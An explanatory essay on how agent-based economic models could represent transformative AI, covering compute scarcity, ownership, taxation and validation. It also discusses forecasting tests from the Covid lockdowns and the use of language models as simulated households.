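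A model needs separate entries for computers and other machines because they lose value at different rates. Wossnig assumes that robots lose 5 per cent of their value a year and AI computing equipment 18 per cent, since the best chips become obsolete within two or three years. A firm with €1 million of equipment would therefore have to earn back €50,000 a year if it owned robots and €180,000 if it owned computers.

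### One firm decides whether to automate

Suppose a task costs $30 in wages or $3 in compute, and a firm does it 100 times a month. Setting up the software costs $5,000. Automation saves $27 per task, or $2,700 a month, so it pays for itself in less than two months:

payback time = 5,000 ÷ (100 × (30 − 3)) = 1.85 months

If a shortage raises the cost of compute to $30 per task, automating saves the firm nothing, so it can't recover the $5,000 and doesn't automate. In practice, it would decide against automating at a lower compute cost. To recover the $5,000 within nine months, which is the K+S limit of three periods when a period is a quarter, it has to save at least $5.56 per task, so it won't automate if compute costs more than $24.44. A firm that has already paid for the set-up would keep using the software until compute cost more than $30.

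The price of compute depends on what other firms do. In one example, 1,000 identical firms have 100,000 of these tasks a month between them, and there is enough compute for 40,000. In a model that fixed the price at $3, every firm would automate almost immediately, and together they would use two and a half times as much compute as exists. If the firms have to bid for compute instead, the price rises to about $24.44, 400 firms automate and 600 keep their workers. The last firm automates after about four years if the supply of compute grows by 25 per cent a year, or after 13 months if it doubles every ten months.

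The shortage also affects who gains from automation. When compute costs $24.44 per task, its owners receive $21.44 of the $27 that each automated task saves. If displaced workers accept lower pay and the wage cost falls to $20 per task, firms will pay no more than $14.44 for compute. In the basic K+S model, lower wages would have no such effect.

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) includes a similar choice in a model of 17 world regions. Businesses can keep their old technology or adopt one that uses more capital and less labour, and they adopt it only where capital is cheap relative to labour. In a scenario with automation ten times as fast as usual, American firms adopt immediately and US GDP is more than 70 per cent higher by 2050. Their investment raises interest rates around the world, and China, where labour is cheaper, doesn't adopt the most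 advanced technology until 2046. World GDP in 2050 is virtually unchanged. Scarce savings delay automation in this model, as scarce compute does in the example.

### Adding a physical sector: the climate precedent

Lamperti and colleagues faced a similar problem when they added energy and the climate to K+S. They call the result the "Dystopian Schumpeter meeting Keynes" (DSK) model. Every machine in it has an energy efficiency and an emission rate as well as a labour productivity, and innovation can change all three. Firms buy their electricity from a single producer, which always runs its cheapest power plants first. Wind and solar plants cost nothing to run, so it switches on fossil-fuel plants only when demand exceeds their capacity. The most expensive plant in use sets the price:

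electricity price = running cost of the most expensive plant in use + mark-up

If that plant costs €5 per unit to run and the mark-up is €2, all electricity sells for €7. If demand falls far enough for renewable plants to cover it, the price drops to €2.

The connection between the economy and the physical sectors is simple. The energy sector takes firms' demand for electricity and returns a price. The climate module takes emissions and returns a temperature, which the program uses to draw random damage for individual firms. A compute sector could work the same way, taking firms' demand for compute and returning a price and a quantity. Data centres would run their most efficient chips first and would buy electricity themselves.

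One rule would have to change. Lamperti and colleagues rule out blackouts, and in the updated version described by Reissl, Fierro and colleagues (2025), in *The DSK stock-flow consistent agent-based integrated assessment model*, the energy sector can build whatever capacity it needs immediately. This is reasonable in a study of how clean the energy is, but it would remove the bottleneck that matters most here. An AI version needs a limit and a construction delay:

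compute delivered = the smaller of demand and capacity

next period's capacity = capacity − worn-out equipment + equipment ordered earlier that is now ready

*GATE* already has similar limits, but a central planner decides how much to build. In an agent-based version, competing companies would each order capacity based on their own forecasts.

The climate results also suggest that a model should not reduce a shortage to a single percentage of GDP. Lamperti and colleagues applied climate shocks that averaged about 1 per cent at first and about 5 per cent by the end of the century. When the shocks destroyed firms' stocks of unsold goods, output in 2100 was 99 per cent of its level without climate damage. When they reduced labour productivity, output was 15 per cent of that level, because lower productivity also held back later improvements. A compute shortage could likewise have very different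 effects depending on whether it interrupted production or research.

### Research by AI systems

Even in the updated DSK model, research budgets pay for human workers. An AI version would add a second kind of researcher:

research effort = human researchers + compute used for research × research per unit of compute

Compute used for research could be producing goods instead, so more research would mean less output today. A discovery would raise AI capability, which would determine the tasks that firms can automate. The share of tasks automated would then be a result of the simulation instead of a path the modeller sets in advance.

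The model would also have to drop the K+S limit of one discovery per period. A modeller could draw the number of discoveries from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur, with an average of 0.3 times the innovation budget. The chance of at least one discovery would be the same as in K+S, but a large budget could produce several. This also solves the conversion problem with shorter time steps, because a quarterly budget of 5 would produce an average of 1.5 discoveries a quarter whether the program ran in quarters or in weeks. The modeller would then need a separate way to represent the growing difficulty of finding ideas, such as lowering the 0.3 as technology improves.

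A model from the research organisation RAND includes a similar feedback between competing blocs. Better AI is used more widely, which pays for more investment in AI, and an early lead can become permanent. An agent-based model could apply this feedback to individual AI developers, some of which would fail or copy each other.

### Firms and their owners

The simulation needs firms that use AI as a tool, firms without staff and firms with AI managers, as well as companies that sell compute and AI. In complexity-econ's program, firms can already be traditional, hybrid or fully automated. Reissl and colleagues contribute two useful rules for competition between firms. Their formula for market shares allows a large firm to lose all its customers in a single period, which was much harder in earlier versions. Households also now fund new firms from their savings, whereas previously the money came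 from outside the model's accounts.

In the DSK model, a new machine maker enters only when another firm fails, and it copies the technology of a randomly chosen competitor. A model of transformative AI should let investors in AI-run firms copy a profitable one at any time.

Somebody has to own all these firms. Wossnig and Reissl and colleagues both publish a balance sheet for the whole economy, and their programs check that it still adds up as the simulation runs. In Wossnig's, households, the government and foreigners hold one kind of share in the entire capital stock. A ledger for transformative AI should separate the assets, as in this invented example:

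| Asset | Workers | Wealthy households | Government | Foreign owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Data centres | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Rights to AI software | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Land and energy sites | 15 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 27 | 108 | 30 | 85 | 250 |

In this example, foreigners own 34 per cent of the wealth. If the rights to AI software triple in value, they will own 44 per cent, even if nobody buys or sells anything. A ledger with only one kind of share would not show this. Land needs its own row because nobody can produce more of it, so its price could rise steeply in a fast-growing economy.

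### Spending from wealth

Reissl and colleagues also replaced the old K+S assumption that households spend everything they earn:

consumption = a × (wages + benefits − taxes) + b × (dividends + interest) + c × bank deposits

The letters a, b and c are the fractions of each that households spend. In Wossnig's version, households also spend 3 per cent of the value of their shares each period.

The 3 per cent of wealth that households spend adds substantially to demand. In the earlier example with a labour share of 5 per cent, households consumed 37.5 out of 100 units, before any spending from wealth. In Wossnig's mature economy, capital is worth at least eight years of output, or 800 units. Spending 3 per cent of that adds 24 units and raises consumption to 61.5, which closes much of the gap in demand. If households spent only 1 per cent, consumption would be 45.5. A forecast of a slump could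 therefore depend on how much of their wealth a few rich owners would spend in an economy that nobody has yet observed.

Reissl and colleagues treat all households as one, so their model can't show which households do the spending. A model of transformative AI would need separate households, each with its own entries in the model's accounts.

### A tax base that can leave

The basic K+S government never loses revenue because someone moves money abroad. Wossnig lets wealthy households respond to a wealth tax in two ways. They declare less of their wealth:

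taxable wealth = wealth at home × (1 − tax rate)^0.75

They also move about 2 per cent of their shares abroad for each percentage point of tax. With a 5 per cent tax, they keep nearly 8 per cent of their wealth abroad and declare about 96 per cent of the rest, so the government collects about 11 per cent less than if nobody had responded.

Benzell and Ye find a much stronger response to corporation tax. When one country alone uses it to fund a basic income of $5,000 a year, AI-intensive businesses leave and every group in the country is worse off. If a progressive income tax or a consumption tax funds the same basic income, GDP is only about 2 to 3 per cent lower by 2050. Wossnig took his two numbers from studies of how people respond to wealth taxes, which are weak evidence of where a company would put a data centre. He compares a country that hosts all the AI computing equipment it uses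 with one that hosts a fifth of it, but the share doesn't respond to tax. A fuller model would let companies choose where to put the equipment by comparing taxes, energy prices and the cost of moving.

Automation also affects what a government spends. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) has a separate sector that produces public services, and usually assumes that automation advances there no faster than in private firms. If people still do the nursing and teaching while private wages rise, public services become more expensive. However, the model assumes a small country that can rent as much capital as it wants at a fixed world price. That assumption would be poor if every country were trying to rent the same chips.

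Voters could change the taxes as well. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) adds elections between two parties to the DSK model. Similar elections could let simulated voters introduce or abolish a tax on AI as unemployment changes.

### Different clocks for different parts

The parts of a model don't all have to use the same time step. Among the climate models compared in *Agent-based Integrated Assessment Models* (2023), some use annual steps, one uses quarterly steps and one uses monthly steps. Reissl and colleagues' model updates the economy every quarter and the climate module once a year. A model of transformative AI could run the compute market every week, let households adjust their spending every month and reset wages once a year.

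### Albert Wenger's open model

No single team is likely to build all nine parts well, so there is a case for a shared model that others can extend. The investor Albert Wenger proposed one in 2026 for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He built it with Anthropic's Claude to test his intuition that a good outcome requires both competition and redistribution, as he explains in *Modeling The AGI Economy* on his blog, Continuations. Anyone can run the model, copy the code or suggest changes.

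The model has four components:

- Firms use AI for some tasks and people for the rest. The automated share starts at 30 per cent and rises along an S-shaped curve over 40 periods.
- A number of identical firms, chosen by the user, compete with each other.
- Ten groups of households own different amounts of capital, and richer groups save more.
- A negative income tax takes money from households with above-average incomes and gives it to the others.

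Wenger's scenarios combine high automation with different policies. With two firms and no redistribution, output rises sharply while the poorest tenth of households can afford less than before. With 30 firms, prices fall but inequality keeps growing. With two firms and a 40 per cent negative income tax, inequality falls but prices stay high. Only many firms and redistribution together give both low prices and low inequality, which Wenger sees as support for his intuition.

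That support is weaker than it looks, because two of the formulas nearly guarantee it. The tax formula is

income after tax = (1 − t) × own income + t × average income

where t is the tax rate. If people don't change how much they work or save, a rate of 40 per cent cuts the Gini coefficient of income by exactly 40 per cent, for example from 0.60 to 0.36. The model also uses a standard theory of competition in which mark-ups shrink as the number of firms grows. If a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by 1 per cent, two firms charge twice their cost and 30 firms charge 3 per cent above it. The fall in the poorest households' purchasing power is more informative, because it depends on wages, prices and ownership together.

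Wenger warns that AI wrote all the code and that it may contain bugs, and he considers checking the model the most important next step. He also lists several gaps: the number of firms never changes during a run, the tax treats wages and capital income alike, and there is no public wealth fund. The model also omits bottlenecks in sectors that are hard to automate, and jobs that people keep because customers prefer a human. It has no components for compute, energy or AI research. It also isn't agent-based, since all the firms are identical and each household group represents a tenth of the population.

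In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) similarly call for economists to contribute theory to a shared model and AI researchers to contribute behaviour learned from data. For an agent-based version, the DSK program is probably the best starting point. It already has competing firms, banks, energy and full accounts, and Reissl and colleagues rewrote it so that users can change its settings without editing the code.

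### Which questions need which parts

In their research agenda in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal ask which inputs will limit growth, what will happen to jobs and wages, and whether a few companies or countries will gain most of the economic power. None of these questions requires a model with every part in full detail.

| Question | Parts it needs most | What can stay simple |
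|---|---|---|
| How many people lose their jobs, and for how long? | Production without labour; all costs in prices; limited compute; several kinds of firm; spending from capital income; short time step | AI research, which can follow a fixed path |
| Who ends up owning the economy? | Ownership ledger; all costs in prices, including licence fees; spending from capital income; entry and copying of firms | The time step |
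| How fast can output grow? | Production without labour; compute and energy capacity; AI research; construction delays | Differences between households |
| Which taxes still raise money? | Mobile tax base; ownership ledger; separate costs for compute, licences and machines | AI research and the time step |

The closure should also suit the question. A model of unemployment must allow output to fall when demand is too low, while a model of long-run growth can more easily assume that savings turn into investment.

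### The price of a bigger model

Every part adds parameters, and data for many of them don't exist. A compute sector needs at least six: starting capacity, construction time, wear, energy use, the rate at which efficiency improves, and how strongly prices respond to a shortage. Trying three values for each gives 729 combinations, or 72,900 simulations at 100 runs each. If all nine parts added four parameters each, three values per parameter would give about 150 quadrillion combinations. Sampling methods can explore a small fraction of these, but they can't determine which values are right.

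Benzell and Ye's model has more than 450 parameters, which they set using sources such as United Nations population data and studies of earlier automation. Comparable sources for AI are scarce. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that the available data don't yet link people's use of AI to changes in their pay well enough to estimate the effect. It therefore assumes that for every dollar AI's owners gain, broad labour income rises by half a cent, and describes such numbers as inputs for testing sensitivity, not estimates. Even the adoption rate depends on how it is measured. In the US Census figures the paper cites, 18 per cent of firms use AI, but these firms account for 32 per cent of employment.

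Another problem is that agent-based models need data on how actors respond to each other. Mi and colleagues point out that economic datasets rarely record households, firms and markets together. For example, a survey may show that a family cut its spending after a layoff, but not how the shops it used to visit responded.

Adding new parts to a model can also disrupt the existing ones. When Reissl and colleagues gave the DSK model full accounts, they changed the behavioural rules as little as possible, but the old settings no longer produced reasonable results. They had to adjust the main parameters by hand until the simulation resembled European data again.

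This favours adding one part at a time, with a switch to turn it off. Wossnig chose the settings of his two-part model of robots and AI so that it reproduces the simpler model's economy until automation begins. A modeller could add a compute sector in a similar way, first giving it unlimited capacity at a constant price and then imposing a limit. If the limit changes unemployment substantially, the sector justifies its six parameters, and collecting better data on chip supply should be a priority. If unemployment barely changes across a wide range of limits, a study of unemployment can leave the sector out.

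## Testing a model against a future with no precedent

Running a simulation with and without a compute sector shows whether the sector changes the results, but not whether the simulation resembles a real economy. Modellers usually judge that by checking whether the model reproduces familiar patterns, fitting its parameters to data, and comparing its forecasts with what happened. All of these methods need data, and there is no fully automated economy to collect it from.

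### Patterns, fits and forecasts

The K+S model's builders list 25 stylised facts that their family of models reproduces, 15 about whole economies and 10 about individual firms and workers. For example, investment swings more than output, and consumption swings less. Most recessions are short, but a few last a long time. When output rises above its trend, unemployment tends to fall, with a correlation of −0.66 between the two.

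Reproducing a single fact proves little about a model. The builders give the example of a medieval theory that explains day and night by having God open and close the curtains of the universe. Reproducing 25 facts at once is a more demanding test, because the same rules have to produce both the economy-wide totals and the behaviour of individual firms. Critics reply that agent-based models have enough parameters to match any pattern. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) set out to answer this objection in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*.

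*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) surveys how economists use these models. Besides checking that a model's output resembles real data, a modeller can have a computer search for the parameter values that bring the simulated totals closest to the real ones. The modeller can also fit the model to data on individual households and firms, if such data exist.

A forecasting simulation also has to start from today's economy, a problem Axtell and Farmer consider unsolved. Nobody knows the savings, debts and plans of every household and firm, so modellers invent individual figures that add up to the published totals. Suppose published figures show that ten firms owe €100 million between them. If each owes €10 million, all ten may survive a bad year, but if one owes the whole amount, it may fail and cause its bank to fail too.

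### When the facts themselves change

Eight of the 25 stylised facts concern jobs, wages or skills. They include the Okun curve, which links higher output to lower unemployment, and the Beveridge curve, which links high unemployment to few vacancies. Under near-total automation, output could boom while hardly anyone had a job, and a model that still produced a normal Okun curve would then be wrong.

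The labour share causes the same problem. Economists long treated its rough stability as a basic fact of growth, and a model with a fixed mark-up reproduces that stability automatically. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls steeply by 2030. A modeller who rejected every setting that made it fall would discard those most relevant to transformative AI.

Even perfect data on the past may not show which of two models to believe, because both can fit the data and still predict different futures. Suppose an hour of work pays €30 and AI can do the same work for €3,000, a cost that halves every year. One model assumes that the wage follows average productivity, which stays constant in this example. A second model also assumes that no firm will pay a person more than the AI would cost. Both models give a wage of €30 for six years. In the seventh, the AI costs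 €23, and the second model's wage falls to that level.

People may also change their behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected to models that assumed habits measured under one policy would persist under another. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any rule of thumb taken from today's economy. Suppose households earning €3,000 a month have always spent 85 per cent of it, or €2,550. If they come to expect that AI will take their jobs, they might spend only 60 per cent, or €1,800. Their spending would fall by 29 per cent before anyone was out of work, and a model using the old rule would not predict the fall.

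The standard remedy is to assume that people have stable preferences and form accurate expectations, then work out what they would do in the new situation. Dosi (2026) argues in *Beyond Schumpeter* that this makes no sense for new technology, because an invention wouldn't be an innovation if people knew what it would be, how likely it was to arrive and what it would cost. This objection is strong, but it doesn't justify fixed rules. Simulated households can revise their rules as they learn, but if they learn only from past data, they will notice a new regime only after it has begun.

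### The case for the method

Agent-based modellers argue that their method suits an economy whose structure keeps changing. According to Dosi, standard statistical methods cope badly with turning points that arise within the economy, because they treat change as an outside shock after which the economy settles into a new equilibrium. He also thinks economists look too hard for one-way causes. His example is asking whether lions cause gazelles or gazelles cause lions, and asking whether automation lowers wages or wages drive automation may be a similar question.

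Hommes and Poledna also point out in *Forecasting economic crises* that economists usually solve standard models by replacing the equations with straight-line approximations around a steady state. This removes the feedback loops through which crises develop. A simulation can keep them, which would be valuable if layoffs, falling sales and bad loans reinforced each other during automation.

The K+S model's builders also say that they aim mainly to explain, and that a wrong theory can forecast well in the short term. For example, someone who expects tomorrow's weather to be like today's will often be right without understanding weather. According to Axtell and Farmer, each run of a simulation proves that a certain outcome follows if the agents start in certain states and follow certain rules. Such a result can refute a claim that something is impossible, such as the claim that an economy can't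 automate fully without a slump, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

Another part of the defence is that simple rules may be sensible behaviour in a confusing world. In K+S simulations, firms that expect tomorrow to be like today do better than firms that use more sophisticated forecasting methods, even though the economy keeps changing. But these simulated economies grow at ordinary K+S rates. If the economy grew at 30 per cent a year, the same rule would underestimate demand every quarter, and a firm would have good reason to drop it.

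This defence is convincing for changes that the model's mechanisms can produce. K+S can generate new industries, bankruptcies and banking crises without the modeller scheduling them, but it can't generate a firm without workers.

### Nearly nine million simulated Austrians

Poledna and colleagues tested an agent-based model with the kind of forecasting test that central banks use. Their simulated Austria has 8.9 million people and firms in 62 industries. Most of the parameters come directly from national accounts, tax records, business registers and similar sources, which leaves much less room to adjust the model until it fits the data.

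Researchers ran the model 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019 and averaged the results. They then compared its forecasts, up to three years ahead, with those of a standard model of the type central banks use and those of a single equation that predicts next quarter's growth only from this quarter's.

| Forecast of Austrian GDP | Typical error of the single equation | Agent-based model's error | Standard model's error |
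|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter ahead | 0.52% | 1.7% smaller | 1.1% smaller |
| 4 quarters ahead | 1.26% | 5.5% larger | 8.2% larger |
| 12 quarters ahead | 2.89% | 2.7% larger | 3.7% smaller |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The agent-based model seemed to do better against a larger statistical model that forecasts eight series together. Its GDP error three years ahead was 49 per cent smaller than the larger model's, but even that difference could easily be due to chance.

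Results for individual industries varied much more. One quarter ahead, the agent-based model's error was 24 per cent smaller than another statistical model's for construction and 39 per cent larger for real estate. Three years ahead, its error for real estate was almost four times as large as the other model's. Poledna and colleagues attribute this partly to the way statisticians estimate rents.

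Matching established methods was an achievement, since no earlier agent-based model had done it, and this one also shows which industries and incomes make up the total. The test was slightly easier than real forecasting because Poledna and colleagues used revised data that nobody had at the time. The larger problem is that the result gives no reason to trust the model on transformative AI. A single equation did just as well in a decade when Austria's economy changed little, and nobody would trust that equation to describe near-total automation.

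In April 2020, Poledna and colleagues also applied the model to a much bigger disturbance, the first Covid lockdown. They predicted that Austrian output would fall by slightly more than 6 per cent that year if the lockdown lasted until mid-May. Output actually fell by 6.6 per cent. Austria locked down again in November, which the scenario left out, so the forecast was probably somewhat lucky.

### Britain's lockdown

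*Production networks and epidemic spreading*, which a team that included Farmer released in May 2020, predicted that the United Kingdom's output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 per cent. The median forecast by other institutions was a fall of 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England forecast a fall of 30 per cent.

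*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) explains how the model works and why the forecast succeeded. The model divides the economy into 55 industries and runs in daily steps. Each industry orders supplies, hires or fires workers, and produces as much as its staff and stocks allow.

The most important choice was how to treat missing supplies. Official tables list restaurants among the inputs to steel, presumably because steel companies have canteens and entertain clients. Closing restaurants would therefore stop steel production in a model that requires every input in fixed proportions, while a model that lets firms substitute inputs freely would allow them to make steel from restaurant meals instead of iron. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do without for two months, and let a shortage stop production only if the input was critical.

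Afterwards, Pichler and colleagues tried 30 combinations of six possible supply shocks and five ways of treating inputs. The average shock ranged from 3 to 28 per cent. With fixed recipes and either of the two most severe shocks, the model predicted a downturn of roughly 50 per cent. In the other 28 combinations, its error for the whole economy was at most about 10 percentage points.

Several of these combinations gave similar totals for different reasons. A mild shock with rigid recipes can reduce output as much as a severe shock with flexible ones. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism. The original forecast was less than one percentage point off for the whole economy, but about 14 points off for the average industry. The model did particularly badly on car manufacturing and air transport.

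It also had only one firm per industry and one household. Its success supports using simple production rules and detailed supply links, but doesn't show whether simulating many separate firms and households is useful.

### Why the lockdown was an easier test

The lockdown was already two months old when the team published its forecast. The government had announced which businesses had to close, and existing data showed which jobs people could do from home. The team therefore had to model how a largely known shock would spread, but didn't have to predict the shock itself.

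A forecast of transformative AI would need to predict both which scenario occurs and what its consequences are. Even for 2030, the GDP gain in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is about 20 times the gain in their modest one. A model could predict every consequence of a scenario correctly and still be far off because it started from the wrong scenario.

The lockdown also left the basic structure of the economy intact. Pichler and colleagues could use a 2014 table of industries' purchases because steelmakers still needed iron and energy in 2020. They limited their simulations to six months, partly because their assumptions about missing supplies hold only for a short time. Automation would change what firms buy, whom they employ and who owns them over a period long enough for everyone to adapt.

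Even a lockdown had unexpected effects. Early estimates of consumer demand relied on a 2006 study in which the US Congressional Budget Office predicted that a pandemic would increase spending on health care. In Britain that spending fell because hospitals cancelled so much non-urgent treatment.

### What modellers can still check

Accounting checks can reveal some errors without any data from the future. The Austrian model by Poledna and colleagues is stock-flow consistent, and its GDP can be calculated from production, income or spending. The three figures should agree, but they won't if the program wrongly counts the compute that firms use up as final spending. Compute and energy need similar checks, since firms can't use more than data centres and power stations supply.

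**Cases with known answers.** Simplified versions of a model should give results that a modeller can work out by hand. Earlier calculations in this account provide several:

- With AI switched off, the program should return the growth and unemployment of the original model.
- If nobody spends any profits, K+S employment should settle at the level given by the simple formula based on the mark-up and the benefit.
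- If machines do all the work, the stock of machines should grow at the rate given by Trammell and Korinek's formula.

A program that fails a test under extreme conditions has a bug or an unnoticed assumption, but one that passes may still go wrong between the extremes, where most of the transition would take place.

Some changes to a model should not affect its results, such as changing the order in which simulated agents act. A computer usually lets them act one after another, and Axtell and Farmer warn that the order can matter. If the same company always bids first for scarce compute, it may come to dominate its industry because of its place in a list. Rerunning the model with the order shuffled would reveal this.

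A model may still rank policies reliably when the size of their effects is uncertain. Wossnig's ranking of taxes, for example, held under large changes in the licence fee. But a modeller should also change the closure, because this can reverse a conclusion. If the government moves 10 units of income from owners, who spend 35 per cent of it, to workers, who spend 85 per cent, consumption rises by 5 units. If weak demand is holding output back, output rises too. If investment absorbs all saving, investment falls by 5 units instead. With three units of capital needed for each unit of annual output, the economy can then produce about 1.7 units less the following year. A policy that does well under both closures deserves much more confidence than one that does well under only one.

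The K+S model's builders argue that whether a mechanism is present usually matters more than its exact strength. Tests should therefore remove whole mechanisms, such as bank lending or research by AI, as well as adjust parameters.

**Early data.** Modellers can also publish forecasts before the outcome is known. At the start of a year, they could predict the price of compute, the share of firms using AI and the wages in a dozen occupations, then check whether their forecasts were more accurate than simply extending last year's trend. As in Austria, the simple method may be hard to beat.

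The most useful occupations for testing the models would be those in which AI has already become cheaper than people. In the example with the €30 wage, data from before the seventh year can't separate the two models, but data from an occupation that has passed that point can. The test would still be only partial, because a translator who loses work today can look for another job, and most of the economy's customers still have wages.

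Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they share few assumptions. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extends the Austrian model with housing markets and other features, so agreement between those two would be weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and K+S. Disagreement can be more informative. If K+S predicts a slump and Wossnig's model predicts a boom from the same automation path, a modeller can put the K+S investment rule into Wossnig's model. If the boom disappears, economists know they need better evidence on how firms invest.

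Comparisons like this take money and staff. Axtell and Farmer point to weather and climate research, where two American centres that maintain shared models receive about $240 million a year. The US National Science Foundation's whole economics programme receives about $30 million.

### Households run by language models

A language model appears to offer a way around the Lucas critique. A modeller can prompt it to answer as a 45-year-old accountant whose profession has just disappeared, and ask what it would buy this month. It will give a plausible answer, even though no fixed spending rule covers that situation.

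However, the language model's answer comes from text written by people who lived in economies based on human work. Using it replaces an assumption that anyone can read with one hidden inside the language model. If a rule has households spending 85 per cent of their wages, a critic can change the figure to 60 and run the simulation again, but a language model has no such number to change. In the simulated Nepalese town, a different language model gave different results.

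Axtell and Farmer raise the related problem that when simulated agents reason in complex ways, it becomes hard to tell whether a result comes from how they reason or how they interact. If every household uses the same language model, a wave of panic saving could come from a quirk of that model rather than from anything in the economy.

Tests against history are difficult too. A language model's training data probably includes accounts of the 2020 lockdown, so if its households save more in a simulated lockdown, the model may be reproducing those accounts. Better tests would use recent surveys or experiments that were not in the training data. Large simulations would also be expensive. Repeating the multi-sector K+S experiments with a language model making one decision per worker per period would take 12.5 billion decisions, which would cost $1.25 million at a hundredth of a cent each.

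Language models are more credible as simulations of AI-run firms, because the software in the simulation can be the same software that sets prices and orders stock in a real business. A modeller can then compare the simulated firm directly with the real one. The modeller would need to repeat the comparison with every new release, because a firm that switches to a better AI system may immediately start following different rules.
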